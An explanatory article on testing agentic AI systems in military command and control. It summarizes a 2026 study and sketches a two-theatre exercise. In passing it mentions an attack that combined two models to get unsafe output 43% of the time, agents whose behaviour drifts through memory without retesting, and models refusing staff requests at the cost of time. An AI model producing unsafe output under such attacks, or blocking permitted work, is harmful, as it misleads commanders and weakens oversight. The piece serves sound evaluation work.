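The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic may change what restrictions suppliers ask for. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government could now use FASCSA against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If companies respond by dropping their restrictions, the government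 will have to rely more on its own rules and tests.

### How to test agents in command

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how far testing can justify confidence in AI agents that help run a headquarters. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts, but ran no tests of their own.

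Under one approach to testing, confidence in a system requires a claim about it, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence still holds once the system is in use. That argument is harder to make for an AI agent than for a missile, which changes little in the month after its test. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently after a month of work, with no change in version number to prompt a new test.

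Richard and colleagues judge a command system by eight criteria. Four concern what people know: the quality of the information, the commander's awareness of the situation, whether the commander understands it correctly, and whether different headquarters share that understanding. The other four are the quality of decisions, their timeliness, the coordination of forces, and whether operators' trust in the system matches its performance.

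They apply these to five imagined scenarios. In one, an agent passes direction from national leaders down to theatre and tactical headquarters and changes priorities as events unfold. A new priority might reflect fresh intelligence, or the agent might have misread what the commander wanted. The output looks the same in both cases, and lower headquarters act on it.

A coalition scenario adds national agents, each with its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules, and another agent that merges their output. When a new country connects its system, the earlier certificate no longer describes the system in use, and it becomes less clear which government is responsible for what. The remaining scenarios cover a naval task group's shared picture, campaign planning, and the allocation of forces within a theatre. In the last, an agent proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between rear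 areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before it begins. A conventional test might treat both as "unit reassignments" and check only one.

Richard and colleagues propose methods to address these problems. Testers would run the same task many times with the same memory and tools to see how much the results vary. They would examine each step an agent took as well as its final answer. They would also plant errors where one agent hands work to another to see whether later agents catch them. After deployment, they could compare the working agent with an unchanged copy of the one they approved. Approval would lapse under conditions set in advance, and a named owner would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

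Testing agents separately is not enough, because agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination. In one experiment, an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure does not predict how often a military system would fail.

The study doesn't address how to show that a person can really supervise such a system, which is the question that matters most to an approver. Richard and colleagues call this the largest gap. They do recommend recording when and why operators reject advice, because operators accept advice more often both when the system improves and when they stop checking it closely.

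### A test with two theatres

None of the five scenarios has two theatres competing for the same forces, but the methods could be adapted to one that does. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

In the test, a Pacific staff, a European staff and a national staff spend six hours on two crises, sharing 50 refuelling aircraft. They use the AI tools in half of the runs and their usual methods in the other half, and the assessors don't know which runs use the tools. Some runs have a crisis in only one theatre, because without them nobody could tell whether a poor result came from a hard crisis or from having two at once.

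In the earlier example, the Pacific plan needs 40 aircraft and the European plan needs 30. Good software would report the shortage before either commander gave an order. It would also show the national staff what each theatre would lose under different divisions of the aircraft, and would not reduce either plan without notice.

European analysts report that a rival's bomber regiment has flown west, while Pacific analysts report that the same regiment is at its base in the east. The software should show both reports with their times and sources and suggest taking a new image. If it counts the regiment twice, commanders in both theatres will ask for more air defences against the same bombers.

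Two hours into the test, the Pacific staff lose their link to the shared inventory for 90 minutes, and their screen still shows 50 free aircraft. If Europe takes 30 and the Pacific then promises 40, the two theatres have committed 70 aircraft when only 50 were free. A simple safeguard is to agree beforehand that each theatre may commit no more than 20 while a link is down, leaving ten for the national staff. The test would show whether the software applies that limit and warns the Pacific staff that their figure is out of date.

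In some runs, organisers could replace the language model without notice, as might happen after a contract dispute or a cyberattack. In others, an agent could work first for a theatre at war and then for one at peace. If it recommended more force in the peaceful theatre than an agent with no such history, it would be carrying over assumptions from the theatre at war.

| Measure | What to record | A warning sign |
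|---|---|---|
| Error | Planted bad recommendations that someone approved, aircraft promised twice, units counted twice | More errors with two theatres than with one |
| Delay | Time for staff work, waiting and deliberation, recorded separately | A faster total only because officers deliberated less |
| Refusals by people | Good and bad recommendations rejected, with reasons | Officers reject good and bad advice equally often |
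| Refusals by software | Requests the model declined, and the time lost | Staff have no other way to finish the task |

A test that measures how often officers reject recommendations has to count rejections of good and bad advice separately. Suppose a test run produces 100 recommendations, ten of them bad, and officers reject five. The approval rate is 95% whichever five they reject. If all five are bad, the officers have caught half of the errors, but if they reject five at random, they will catch an average of one bad recommendation every two runs.

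Such a test would need many runs. Suppose officers approve 10% of the planted errors with one theatre active and 20% with two. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 200 planted errors in each condition, or 20 runs with ten errors each. But results within a run are not independent, because one tired officer or one agent's faulty memory can affect all ten. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 raises the number to about 38 runs in each condition, or 76 six-hour exercises in all.

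Organisers could do many of the runs with software alone to find double-booked aircraft and refusals by the model, but they need people to test whether officers catch bad advice. With six runs in each condition, they would probably miss a rise from 10% to 20% but could detect one from 10% to 40%.
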